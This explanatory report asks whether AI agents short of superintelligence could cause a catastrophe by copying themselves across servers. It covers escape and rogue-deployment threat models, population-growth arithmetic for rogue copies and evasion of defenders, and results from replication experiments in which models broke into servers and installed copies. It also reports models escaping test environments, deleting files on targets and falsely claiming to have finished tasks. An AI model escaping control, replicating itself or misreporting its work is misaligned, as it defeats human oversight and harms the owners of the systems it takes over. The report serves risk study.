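# Could an AI system short of superintelligence cause a catastrophe by copying itself across computers and prompting itself?

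## The scenario and its terms

Autonomous replication means an AI model setting up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. Researchers have tested models for the necessary abilities since 2023. The subject reached the general news in the summer of 2026, after models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other companies' systems, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Discussions of runaway AI often assume a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly everything. The question here is whether a much weaker system could cause a catastrophe by copying and prompting itself.

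In the scenario, a capable model gets a copy of itself running on computers that its maker does not control. The copy rents or breaks into more computers and starts further copies there. Each copy works towards some goal by writing itself an instruction, carrying it out and writing the next, without orders from anyone. The people who could stop the copies notice late or not at all, and the copies run long enough to do catastrophic harm, for instance by attacking power grids or banks.

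Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described a version of this scenario in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). A system that bends the rules to reach its goals might arrange to run on rented cloud hardware. Then "there's no one to turn you off", because the system pays its own bills or whoever pays them doesn't know it is there. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a swarm of agents could take over the internet in as little as six to twelve months. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, was unimpressed by the summer's incidents because, he said, the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in test environments with very lax security. Part of this dispute is about what the terms mean, which is easier to settle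 than the part about facts.

### Models, harnesses and self-prompting

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its weights are the numbers set during training, which are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model, which is called inference. The largest models need a cluster, a group of networked computers used together, such as rented servers in one data centre.

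Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot turn those copies off. Other developers keep the weights on machines they control and sell access over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends text to the model and receives text back. The developer can log this traffic, refuse a request or close the customer's account.

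A model on its own produces a stretch of text and stops. Programmers turn it into an agent by adding a harness (often called scaffolding), software that gives the model tools and memory and feeds its output back to it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the cycle with a harmless task, summarising a text file. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the goal and a list of available actions, such as running a command or looking at a web page. The model writes that it must read the file before summarising it, then writes the action it has chosen. The harness carries out that action, adds the action and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back. The prompt now includes the contents of the file, so the model writes the summary and reports that it has finished.

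In self-prompting, also called chained prompting, an agent writes the next instruction for itself or for another copy and keeps working without a human turn. A person types one instruction at the start, and everything after that comes from the model's own output, returned to it as input. In two of the three harnesses that Kinniment and colleagues built, the model could also hand a task to a new copy that started with no record of the earlier work. In one long run, an agent took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks this way.

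Ordinary coding assistants also depend on this loop. One weakness is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record grew too long, the simplest of the 2023 harnesses dropped the earliest actions. Some agents also get stuck repeating themselves. An agent pursuing one aim for weeks therefore needs notes that it can store outside the model and read again.

### What "short of superintelligence" means

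"Short of superintelligence" here means roughly as capable as a skilled person at many computer tasks, such as writing software or running servers, but with some weak spots. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, has three tiers for loss of control, with a similar dividing line between the second and third. In the second tier, a model's impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks". In the third, it is superior to the most expert humans at most complex projects. The scenario concerns the second tier and below. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory. The second includes models that can reliably evade detection under many kinds of test, so a model may not be easy to monitor even if its skill is only human-level. The strongest public models of late 2026 match or exceed skilled humans on many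 computer tasks, and often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

A model's capability is what it can do when told to try, and its propensity is what it tends to do of its own accord. The two need separate evidence. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure only capability, so when a model refused a task on ethical grounds, a human overseer overrode the refusal. In the long run just mentioned, a mock phishing attack on a consenting student, the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Such a test can show that a model is able to copy itself, but not whether it ever would. Misra does not deny that the agents got out, and his complaint is largely about propensity.

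### Two things called replication

The claim that an AI copied itself can mean either of two things. The model's weights may have ended up on new hardware and run there, or the agent may have copied only its instructions and memory, a handful of text files, and the new copy still calls a model hosted elsewhere.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, compares the size of a model's weights with the size of the files that make one agent distinct from another. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about one terabyte. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, the agent's files come to about 50 kilobytes, or one part in twenty million. Even with a megabyte of accumulated notes, they upload in about a second on a slow home connection, while the weights would take more than nine days. Data centres have far faster links, but the weights also need a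 cluster with enough memory to hold them, whereas the text files need only a cheap rented server.

In the essay's harmless example, a user named Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a hosting service. While she sleeps, the agent rents a small server on her account, installs the harness, copies its files and starts the new instance. By morning there are two agents with the same personality and instructions. Alice asked for this and can undo it, but problems begin when the person loses control or stops paying attention.

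The second kind of agent is easier to copy but less independent, because it can't think unless a company answers its requests. That company can cut it off, and so can the firm that rents out the server or whoever handles the agent's money. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, a lasting problem rather than a threat to civilisation. It treats the copying of weights as far more dangerous, reasoning that only a very advanced model could manage it. That reasoning fits models whose weights are protected by a company, but it fits open-weight models less well, because anyone can download their weights. The two kinds can also merge. An agent made of text files can switch from one hosted model to another, and if it switches to an open-weight model on a machine it controls, no model company can cut it off.

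A hop is one step in a chain of replication, from a machine already running a copy to a new one. An AI worm is self-spreading malware that uses a language model to choose how to enter each new machine, whereas older worms follow a fixed routine.

### Breaking in, breaking out and escape

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) proposes four categories for general readers, because people often mean different things by "rogue AI". The categories are breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, at a cost that Sourbut puts in the trillions of dollars a year worldwide and considers largely manageable. Breaking out is leaving the confined environment where a developer has placed a model. Both have happened, and the break-in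 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved both. Full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may not be far off.

In this report, full escape means that a model runs on hardware that its developer cannot control. An agent that breaks out of a test environment may still depend on weights in its developer's data centre, in which case the developer can stop it by ceasing to run the model. After a full escape, the developer no longer has that option. In insider infiltration, the uncontrolled activity happens within an organisation that believes its systems are under control.

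Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the term "rogue deployment" for both hypothetical cases. A rogue deployment is a set of copies running without the permission or knowledge of those responsible for the model, inside or outside the company that made it. Defences that detect the theft of large files would miss an internal rogue deployment, because only an external one requires the weights to leave the company.

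### How much harm is a catastrophe?

Two published thresholds for a catastrophe are far apart. The lower one is in California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to disclose how they plan to mitigate catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Its threshold is a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or, in the wording given by Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people".

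The cause has to be of a certain kind too. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists three:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an unsupervised act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of the developer or user.

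Rogue copies that attacked other people's computers would meet the second and third descriptions at once.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's in people and 200 times in money. An outbreak that destroyed $5 billion of property and injured nobody would count as a catastrophe under California's figures but fall far below OpenAI's. The company uses both thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses 50 deaths or $1 billion to satisfy the law, while OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious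 risks.

So the answer to this report's question depends partly on the choice of threshold. It may also depend on details of California's wording that are hard to apply to self-copying software. Copies that spread for months and did a little damage on each of many machines might count as one incident or as thousands. Much of the cost of a cyberattack is also lost business, which OpenAI's term "economic damage" plainly includes but California's term "property" may not.

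### The origin of the idea, and what would have to be true

The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the proposal to July 2023. In their evaluation paper, Kinniment and colleagues consider a system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, through freelance work or crime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its weights and harness on new systems and improve itself; and recognise that a strategy is failing and adopt another. They chose not to require that the model be able to steal its own weights, because weights can also leak or be stolen by someone else, and they wanted a threshold that would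 still be useful after that happened.

They then built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks, ranging from searching a file system to retraining a small open model. They intended nearly all of the tasks to be clearly easier than surviving in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the researchers concluded that they were far from capable of ARA. This finding applies to the models of 2023. The researchers declined to extend it to the next generation, since a better harness or further training could make even the same model much more capable.

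Anthropic adapted the idea to give more weight to exploiting software flaws and deceiving people. OpenAI added resistance to shutdown and crimes that together cause severe harm. In 2025, however, it judged the threat model too immature to track as closely as biological weapons or cyberattacks. METR itself published a fuller threat model in 2024.

ARA describes abilities, and a catastrophe would take more than abilities. Six conditions would all have to hold:

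1. A copy of the model is running that nobody controls, whether it escaped, somebody stole or downloaded the weights, or an owner stopped paying attention.
2. It has computers to run on, and for a large model these must be powerful ones.
3. It keeps running through crashes, unpaid bills, closed accounts and its own mistakes.
4. The copies grow in number, which requires each to start, on average, more than one new copy before it is lost.
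5. The copies hold to a harmful aim over all that time. A person may have supplied it, or it may have come out of training that went wrong.
6. Nobody notices and stops them in time. An oversight gap is a place where this could happen: a place where a model could act and nobody is placed, equipped or obliged to notice.

The six conditions are not independent, so listing them separately can make the scenario look less likely than it is. If they were independent and each had an even chance, all six would hold about once in 64 times. But a model good enough to earn money and rent servers is probably good enough to restart itself after a crash, and a larger population is harder to remove, though easier to notice. The growth needed to meet the fourth condition also depends on the amount of damage, because causing $1 billion of damage might take far fewer copies than causing several hundred billion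 dollars of damage.

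## Arguments about how far rogue copies could multiply

Full escape is still hypothetical, so estimates of how large a population of rogue copies could grow extrapolate from measurable quantities, such as server rental prices and the number of days an intruder goes unnoticed.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a November 2024 essay by METR, describes a sequence in which a model's weights escape their developer's control, copies acquire computers, their numbers grow, they evade shutdown, and they do harm. METR found no decisive barrier to this but gave the threat lower priority. Google DeepMind and other researchers had proposed something similar in May 2023 under the name self-proliferation, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. In their version, an AI system repeats a loop of earning money, acquiring resources, and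 copying and improving itself, with the larger fleet earning more money each time.

### Income, rent and reliability

Money is the easiest part to quantify. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, doubts that any of this will happen soon but grants that the income is plausible. He writes that legal online work pays little per task, but a program working around the clock could cover its running costs that way, though probably not the cost of training new models. Crime, he writes, pays far more but attracts police and security researchers. He puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, and North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts in 2022 at between $600 million and $1 billion.

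*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) that can run a model with 27 billion weights. At the higher price, running one copy for a year costs about $17,500. A single $5 million payment would keep about 285 copies running for a year, and $600 million would keep about 34,000 running. Working round the clock, 34,000 copies would put in as many hours as about 143,000 people working forty-hour weeks.

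That last figure measures hours rather than work done, and it is for a 27-billion-weight model, which is much weaker than the best available. Rogue copies would also lack the state protection that North Korea's thieves have. Still, the sums suggest that the cost of renting computers would not by itself keep the population small.

METR's later work gives a better idea of which step might fail. In a late-2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR named rogue replication as one of two main precursors to a serious risk of AI takeover, along with AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. It measured the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that the model completes half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes. An aggressive extrapolation reached about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, and METR considered even 20 hours too little for rogue replication.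 The tasks it put beyond 20 hours included setting up inference that survives hardware failures, which any long-lived copy would need.

METR also expected agents to do worse outside the test suite than in it. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Rogue copies would have to work reliably while police and fraud-prevention teams looked for them, and METR judged it very unlikely that they could do so within six months. OpenAI reviewed and approved the text before publication, and METR relied on several of the company's assurances without verifying them.

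Those six months have passed, and public models now often manage day-long software tasks. This weakens the argument from short time horizons, but it still has some force. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, suggests that autonomous replication requires the ability to complete tasks that take weeks. Success at coding is also weak evidence that a model could deceive a fraud team.

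A finding of "no decisive barrier" shows that each stage is possible, but not how often a real model would get through them all. That depends on rates that nobody has measured outside a laboratory, two of which determine whether the population of copies grows at all.

### The condition for growth

Suppose that each copy makes b working copies a day, and that a fraction d of all copies disappears each day because defenders find them, bills go unpaid or machines crash. A population of N copies then gains bN a day and loses dN, a net change of (b − d)N. If both happen continuously, and there are N₀ copies at the start, the expected number after t days is

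N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

where e is the constant 2.718. The population grows only if b exceeds d.

In an invented example where b is 0.2 and d is 0.1 per day, the population doubles about every 7 days, so 100 copies become about 2,000 in a month. If defenders raise d to 0.25 and b stays the same, the population halves about every 14 days, and 100 copies become about 22 in a month. Equivalently, the population grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, during its lifetime. A copy lasts ten days on average and makes two others when d is 0.1, but lasts four days and makes 0.8 when d is 0.25.

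So defenders need to remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves, but they do not need to find every copy at once. Shutting down servers is one way to raise d, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes too far in claiming that shutdowns become ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. Delay does make recovery slower. In the example, 100 copies left alone for 90 days become about 810,000. If defenders then raise d to 0.25, they need another 180 days to get back to 100.

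Air and colleagues report that each copy in their experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to make. They contrast this with the median of ten days that organisations take to detect an intruder, a figure from the security company Mandiant. If defenders removed half of all copies within ten days, d would be about 0.07 per day, and each copy would have to copy itself successfully only about once every two weeks to keep the population level. In practice, copies would probably have to succeed more often than that, because they ought to be easier to notice than an ordinary intruder. A copy of a large model takes over an expensive GPU and, in these experiments, brought about 119 gigabytes of weights with it. But Air and colleagues point out that companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size.

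Spread through household devices would be slower. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest a doubling time of days. In the formula, doubling every two days means b exceeds d by about 0.35, and doubling every week means it exceeds d by 0.1.

The formula gives an average, and chance has a large effect on small populations. If each copy multiplies or is lost independently of the others, a line that starts from a single copy dies out with probability d/b. When b is 0.2 and d is 0.1, that probability is one half, even though the expected population doubles every week. With ten copies at the start, the chance that every line dies out is about one in a thousand. A first escape could therefore easily fail, and its failure would be weak evidence about whether a tenth would fail too.

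### Where the formula fails

Exponential growth can't continue indefinitely, because b falls as copies use up the machines they can reach. If 10,000 machines are suitable and b shrinks in proportion to the share still free, growth in the example stops at 5,000 copies, where each copy makes just enough others to replace the losses. The limit depends heavily on how many machines are suitable. For models that need data-centre GPUs, Air and colleagues think suitable machines are still a small fraction of servers on the internet.

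The formula holds b and d constant, but defenders learn during an outbreak and may identify a new worm's signature within days. Rohlf attributes the decline of internet-wide worms since the 2010s to faster patching and a less uniform internet, which both lower b, and to security teams organising to neutralise outbreaks as they happened, which raises d. An AI worm would partly undo the benefit of a less uniform internet, since it can choose a different way into each kind of machine. If the copies differ, the average d will also drift down without any copy planning it, because the ones that are harder to find will last longer.

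The formula assumes that copies are lost at a steady rate, but copies that share a hosting company, a payment account or a software fault can all fail within hours. Agents that copy only their text files are more vulnerable to this than agents that also copy their weights and run in several countries. Even a mass failure may not be permanent, because someone can restart a stored copy.

### A worst case of 13,000 copies

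Palisade Research, the security lab where Air and colleagues did their experiments, has built a public simulator of unchecked spread. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the copying times and success rates that Palisade measured, and assumes that each copy goes on to make more copies and that targets never run out. The most striking result the article reports is 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, from a run using the figures for Anthropic's model Opus.

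If that run began with one copy, the population doubled about every 53 minutes, which makes b about 19 a day. To keep such an outbreak from growing, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about an hour and a quarter. Another twelve hours at the same pace would produce 169 million copies. The model that Opus installed in the experiments needs two H100s, a more powerful data-centre GPU, so even the first 13,000 copies would need 26,000 reachable and badly defended H100s.

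Palisade's researchers stressed that the result was an upper limit, because they had given their test machines weak defences and told the agents which ones to attack. Outside the test, an agent would have to find its own targets. Air and colleagues call this the likely main bottleneck, but they did not test it at scale. If finding and entering a suitable machine took a week instead of an hour, b would be about 0.14, and the population would double every five days even if nobody removed any copies.

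Another weakness of the Opus figure is that Opus could not copy itself, because Anthropic holds its weights. In the experiments it instead installed Qwen, a less capable open-weight model. Opus succeeded in 81% of the attempts it did not refuse, compared with 19% for that version of Qwen, so a chain that Opus started would continue at Qwen's slower rate from the first copy onwards. The simulator is useful for seeing how fast the copying step could go if nothing else limited it, but not for forecasting how fast copies would actually spread.

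### A small share of the world's computing power

Critics of the scenario often begin by arguing that rogue copies would be short of computing power. Leading AI companies have far more than the copies could gather, and they use it to build better models. The copies would also spend much of their effort on hiding. The more hardware they bought, the more visible they would become, because purchases worth millions of dollars attract scrutiny. Stealing access to hardware would also be risky, since the owners of a valuable cluster lose money when somebody else uses it and so have a strong reason to look for intruders.

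This argument is convincing for a contest for control of the world, in which an opponent's strength matters as much as one's own, but less so for damage. If the world had ten million comparable GPUs (a round number for illustration), the 34,000 copies in the earlier calculation would occupy about a third of one per cent of them. That share would be far too small to catch up with the leading companies. But losing its records harms a hospital just as much when the attacker has a small share of global computing. For a threshold of $1 billion in damage, the absolute number of copies and what each can do matter more than the share. For several hundred billion dollars, the share begins to matter again, because the copies would have to keep operating against a large and well-funded response.

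A rogue population could also, in principle, get more machines by using a smaller model, though it would then be limited to that model's weaker abilities. Air and colleagues note that two of the models they tested, with 27 and 35 billion weights, are small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards. Those cards belong to millions of owners, few of whom monitor them as closely as data centre staff monitor servers.

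### Criminals already do this

People already break into computers for money, and some have written self-spreading software. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known techniques than about rogue AI acting on its own. Sourbut considered today's cybercrime costly but largely manageable. If that is right, perhaps the world could also manage a few rogue AIs committing similar crimes.

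One reply is that the threat of prison does not deter software. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor, with motives unlike a person's and perhaps impossible to deter. Rohlf, who dismisses doomsday scenarios, agrees about deterrence: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." Human criminals also have reasons to limit the damage they do. A ransomware gang needs a victim who can still pay, but a rogue copy with some other aim might not.

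The point about deterrence is right but limited, because police can seize a server without deterring the program on it, and every removal counts in the growth condition. Borders are a more practical difficulty, though human criminals exploit them too. In one Palisade run, copies ended up in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The Decoder reported that Palisade called this a jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut such an agent down.

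The objection does change how the scenario would probably begin. A frontier model acting for itself would first have to steal or recreate its own weights and then find hardware that can run them. Air and colleagues count these as additional barriers, but a criminal who downloads an open-weight model faces neither. Self-copying agents may well come from somebody who released them on purpose and then lost control of them, or never wanted control. This makes the scenario more ordinary but not less likely.

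### Better models under human control

Companies and governments will have stronger models than rogue copies do, and can use them to find and repair flaws before the copies exploit them. Rohlf expected AI to help defenders significantly and attackers only marginally. There is some evidence for the benefit to defenders. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's Mythos models have found thousands of serious flaws that nobody knew about, while open-weight models have yet to catch up, though they probably soon will. This gives defenders a temporary head start.

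However, a fix protects only the people who install it. Rohlf himself observes that solutions to many criminal tactics exist but are "not evenly distributed or deployed". A rogue copy can look for the worst-defended machine able to run it, whose owner may not have updated anything in years. Defenders also have to pay for their computing power, while copies on stolen machines do not. Better defences could therefore greatly shrink the pool of targets but still leave a smaller population of copies that is hard to eradicate.

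Rohlf also thought autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model in 2024 could break into systems in real time. That reason no longer holds, because agents in 2026 did so against Palisade's deliberately weak targets. His argument about defenders did not depend on models lacking this ability.

If millions of authorised agents offer the same online work, competition should push its price down towards the cost of running a model, leaving a rogue copy that pays full rent with little money for new copies. A copy on a stolen machine pays no rent, and if it earns money through crime, it does not have to compete with authorised agents on price. So competition might limit the number of rogue copies while making those that remain more likely to rely on crime.

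Some sceptics accept most of this but think attention should go to models used inside companies instead. Companies are voluntarily giving AI models access to sensitive work, and an untrustworthy model with that access would not need to rent a server or hide from the police. METR also noted in its 2025 assessment that models might sabotage AI developers from within without ever being capable of rogue replication. This is a good reason to spend more effort on models inside companies, but it does not affect whether b exceeds d for copies outside them.

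### Numbers and ability

The remaining objection, that greater numbers do not make up for limited ability, bears most directly on systems short of superintelligence. A thousand mediocre chess players do not add up to a grandmaster, and a thousand copies of one model are less varied than a thousand people.

Whether more copies help depends on the task. Suppose an attempt works 1% of the time, takes almost no effort and leaves no trace when it fails. Then 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Searching for neglected machines is roughly like this, so having many copies helps a model spread. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so if one copy fails because it does not understand something, the others will probably fail for the same reason.

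Long tasks are harder because more steps have to go right. If an operation has twenty steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole operation succeeds about 12% of the time. Copies can make up for this by repeating the attempt if they are able to start again, but not if the first failure alerts the people under attack. In METR's measurements, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes half the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about half an hour. More copies can divide up a job and check one another's work, which helps when the job divides cleanly and mistakes are easy to recognise, but helps less with a job like keeping a secret for months.

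Copies become harder to hide as they multiply. If each copy has one chance in a thousand each month of making a mistake that exposes all the others, a single copy is fairly safe, but a thousand copies have a 63% chance of exposure in the first month. Separating the copies into groups that don't know about each other would limit the loss, but it would also make it harder for them to work together on anything difficult. A population could spread across many neglected machines and still be unable to bring down a well-defended power grid.

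## Experiments on copying between servers

In the growth condition, b is the number of working copies that each copy makes in a day. Nobody can measure b for rogue copies while none are at large, but researchers can tell an agent to copy itself in a laboratory and count how often it succeeds. They first tested the necessary skills separately, and later tested the whole process.

### Tests of separate skills

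The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) is a set of tests that the institute, a government body, built by fault-tree analysis. Engineers use this method to work out how a system could fail. They start from the unwanted event, list what would have to happen first, and split each item until they reach something small enough to test. For a model copying itself across the internet, the analysis gave four domains: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up on new computers, and staying there without coming back under human control. Under these domains the institute wrote 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all. (Its announcement gives 65 in one place and 86 in another. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench*, a page on a site that tracks such scores, also gives 86.)

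In one of the easier tasks, an agent opens an account with a simulated cloud company. In one of the harder ones, it sets up a copy of itself on another machine in a closed test network, and that copy then has to do the same. The best of seven models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest version of each counted. The score measures how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt would score about 50%.

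Models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as a cloud company's website. They failed completely at an identity check like those banks run on new customers, and they struggled to get weights past realistic protections or set up an agent that would keep running.

The institute designed these tests to support a claim of safety. If copying requires all of these skills and a model lacks one, the model probably can't copy itself, and its developer can cite that when deciding whether to release it. Passing every test would not prove that a model can copy itself, because a real attempt has to combine the steps without anybody noticing. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate unasked.

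The claim that one missing skill rules out self-copying holds only if every route needs that skill. Failing an identity check stops an agent from renting computers, honestly or by fraud, but not from taking over other people's machines. Similarly, a person who starts with an open-weight model does not have to steal any weights.

Models can also score low because they are reluctant to do the tasks. The researchers saw models claim to have finished tasks on which they had done nothing, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts that seemed unethical. By December 2025 the institute had still not caught a model deliberately underperforming to hide an ability, but a refusal lowers the score whatever its motive.

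Scores have risen quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute compared models on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models of summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The best five models were good at simplified versions of the early stages, getting money and computing power, but weak at setting themselves up on a new machine and staying there. Those figures are more than a year old, and later experiments show large gains in setting up on a new machine.

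In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) gave eight models five smaller tasks and recorded 26 successes out of 40. The furthest-reaching task only required an agent to copy its code to a neighbouring test environment, and the copy did not have to run.

### Copying onto a machine that is already open

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai instead tested the whole copying cycle in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. They put each model in a harness and told it to set up a running copy of itself on the same machine. A trial succeeded if it ended with a second model and a second harness running independently of the originals. The Llama agent succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10.

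Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen. But the trials do show that both models could copy themselves without human help, sometimes in more than 30 steps. Some failures came from basic mistakes. In three trials the Llama agent never worked out how to copy itself. For instance, it didn't recognize that a copy needs its own running model, or it started a dummy program in place of the model. Another agent suspected that two programs were in conflict and shut down the model it was running on, which ended the trial. Neither model refused the task in any trial.

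OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own, stronger models could not complete several of the main steps. The Fudan team attributed the difference mostly to its harness, which made the model plan further ahead. This is a reasonable criticism of the companies' tests, because a low score may reflect a poor harness, and the companies had published too little about theirs for anyone to check.

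The claim about a "red line" is harder to defend. Critics replied that the agents had done little more than copy a working installation to another place on a computer they already controlled. Nobody had locked the machine, it had enough GPUs for two copies, and all the necessary files were in one folder. Critics also pointed out that an ordinary computer virus with a language model packed inside it would copy itself too, even if the model contributed nothing. On this view, copying becomes a new danger only when the model does something the virus can't, such as finding its own way into a machine or earning the money to rent one.

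The critics are right about the counts, which all come from a single machine. Pan and colleagues first used two computers on a local network, with compressed versions of the models, and reported that an agent copied itself from one to the other. They then moved to one isolated machine for safety. Even in the two-computer trial, the second computer was theirs and was already set up to receive the copy.

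In March 2025 the team published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which tested 32 systems ten times each. This time the agent had to log in to a service to obtain a separate container, a walled-off environment that behaves like another computer, and put the copy there. The researchers had left some necessary software off the installation list. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The highest success rate the study gives for a single model in this test is 7 out of 10, reached by both Mistral Large, with 123 billion weights, and a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. A Qwen2.5 model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded 3 times out of 10.

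Systems with more capable models succeeded more often. The correlation between success rate and score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was about 0.69, and no system whose model scored below 39 succeeded. None of these models needed special training to copy itself. The skill seems to come with being good at language and computer commands, so developers who improve their models for ordinary programming are probably improving this skill too.

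The larger study addresses only part of the criticism. The target container was on the same physical server, with a data-centre GPU set aside for it, and the researchers supplied the login details. The Fudan experiments mainly test one of the four abilities in METR's definition of autonomous replication, which is installing weights and a harness on a new system. The agents also changed their plans when something failed, which is part of a second ability, but they earned no money and found no computers for themselves. The easy conditions also explain how these agents succeeded in the same year that the AI Security Institute found stronger models weak at setting themselves up on new machines. The institute's tasks included building a lasting installation from scratch.

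The team also tested targets with missing software, network ports already in use or too little disk space. Their best agent copied itself in these conditions too, sometimes stopping other programs on the target or deleting files there to make room. On somebody else's computer, this would cause damage even if the copy did nothing further.

### Breaking in first

In experiments by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, published in May 2026, an agent had to break into the target before it could copy anything. The target was a web server with one deliberate flaw, which the agent had to find and use to get login details. It then had to take full control of the server, copy over a model and a harness, and start the model. A run counted as a success once the new copy answered a request. In most runs the attacking and target machines were containers on one GPU server, joined by a private network.

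The table gives the results for a single hop against the same server. A refusal is a run in which the model declined the task.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
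| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The count rose from 2 of 36 for Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 29 of 36 for Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. This increase is far too large to be due to chance.

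According to the records of each step, the later models improved at moving a very large set of files and getting a model server to run. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and had a working copy in 2. Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, transferred the weights in 32 and had a working copy in 6. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs, transferred the weights in 35 and had a working copy in 29. The targets were so easy to break into that the experiments could not have shown any improvement in hacking.

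Many of the open-weight models' runs failed between one step and the next. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, the researchers had these agents hand the copying over to a new sub-agent once they controlled the server. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 30 of the 47 runs that it did not refuse, but it started the sub-agent in only 15 of those 30. A test of separate skills, like RepliBench, could easily miss such failures. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the handover to full memory or slow transfers rather than a lack of ability. If they are right, the success rates may understate what the same models could do.

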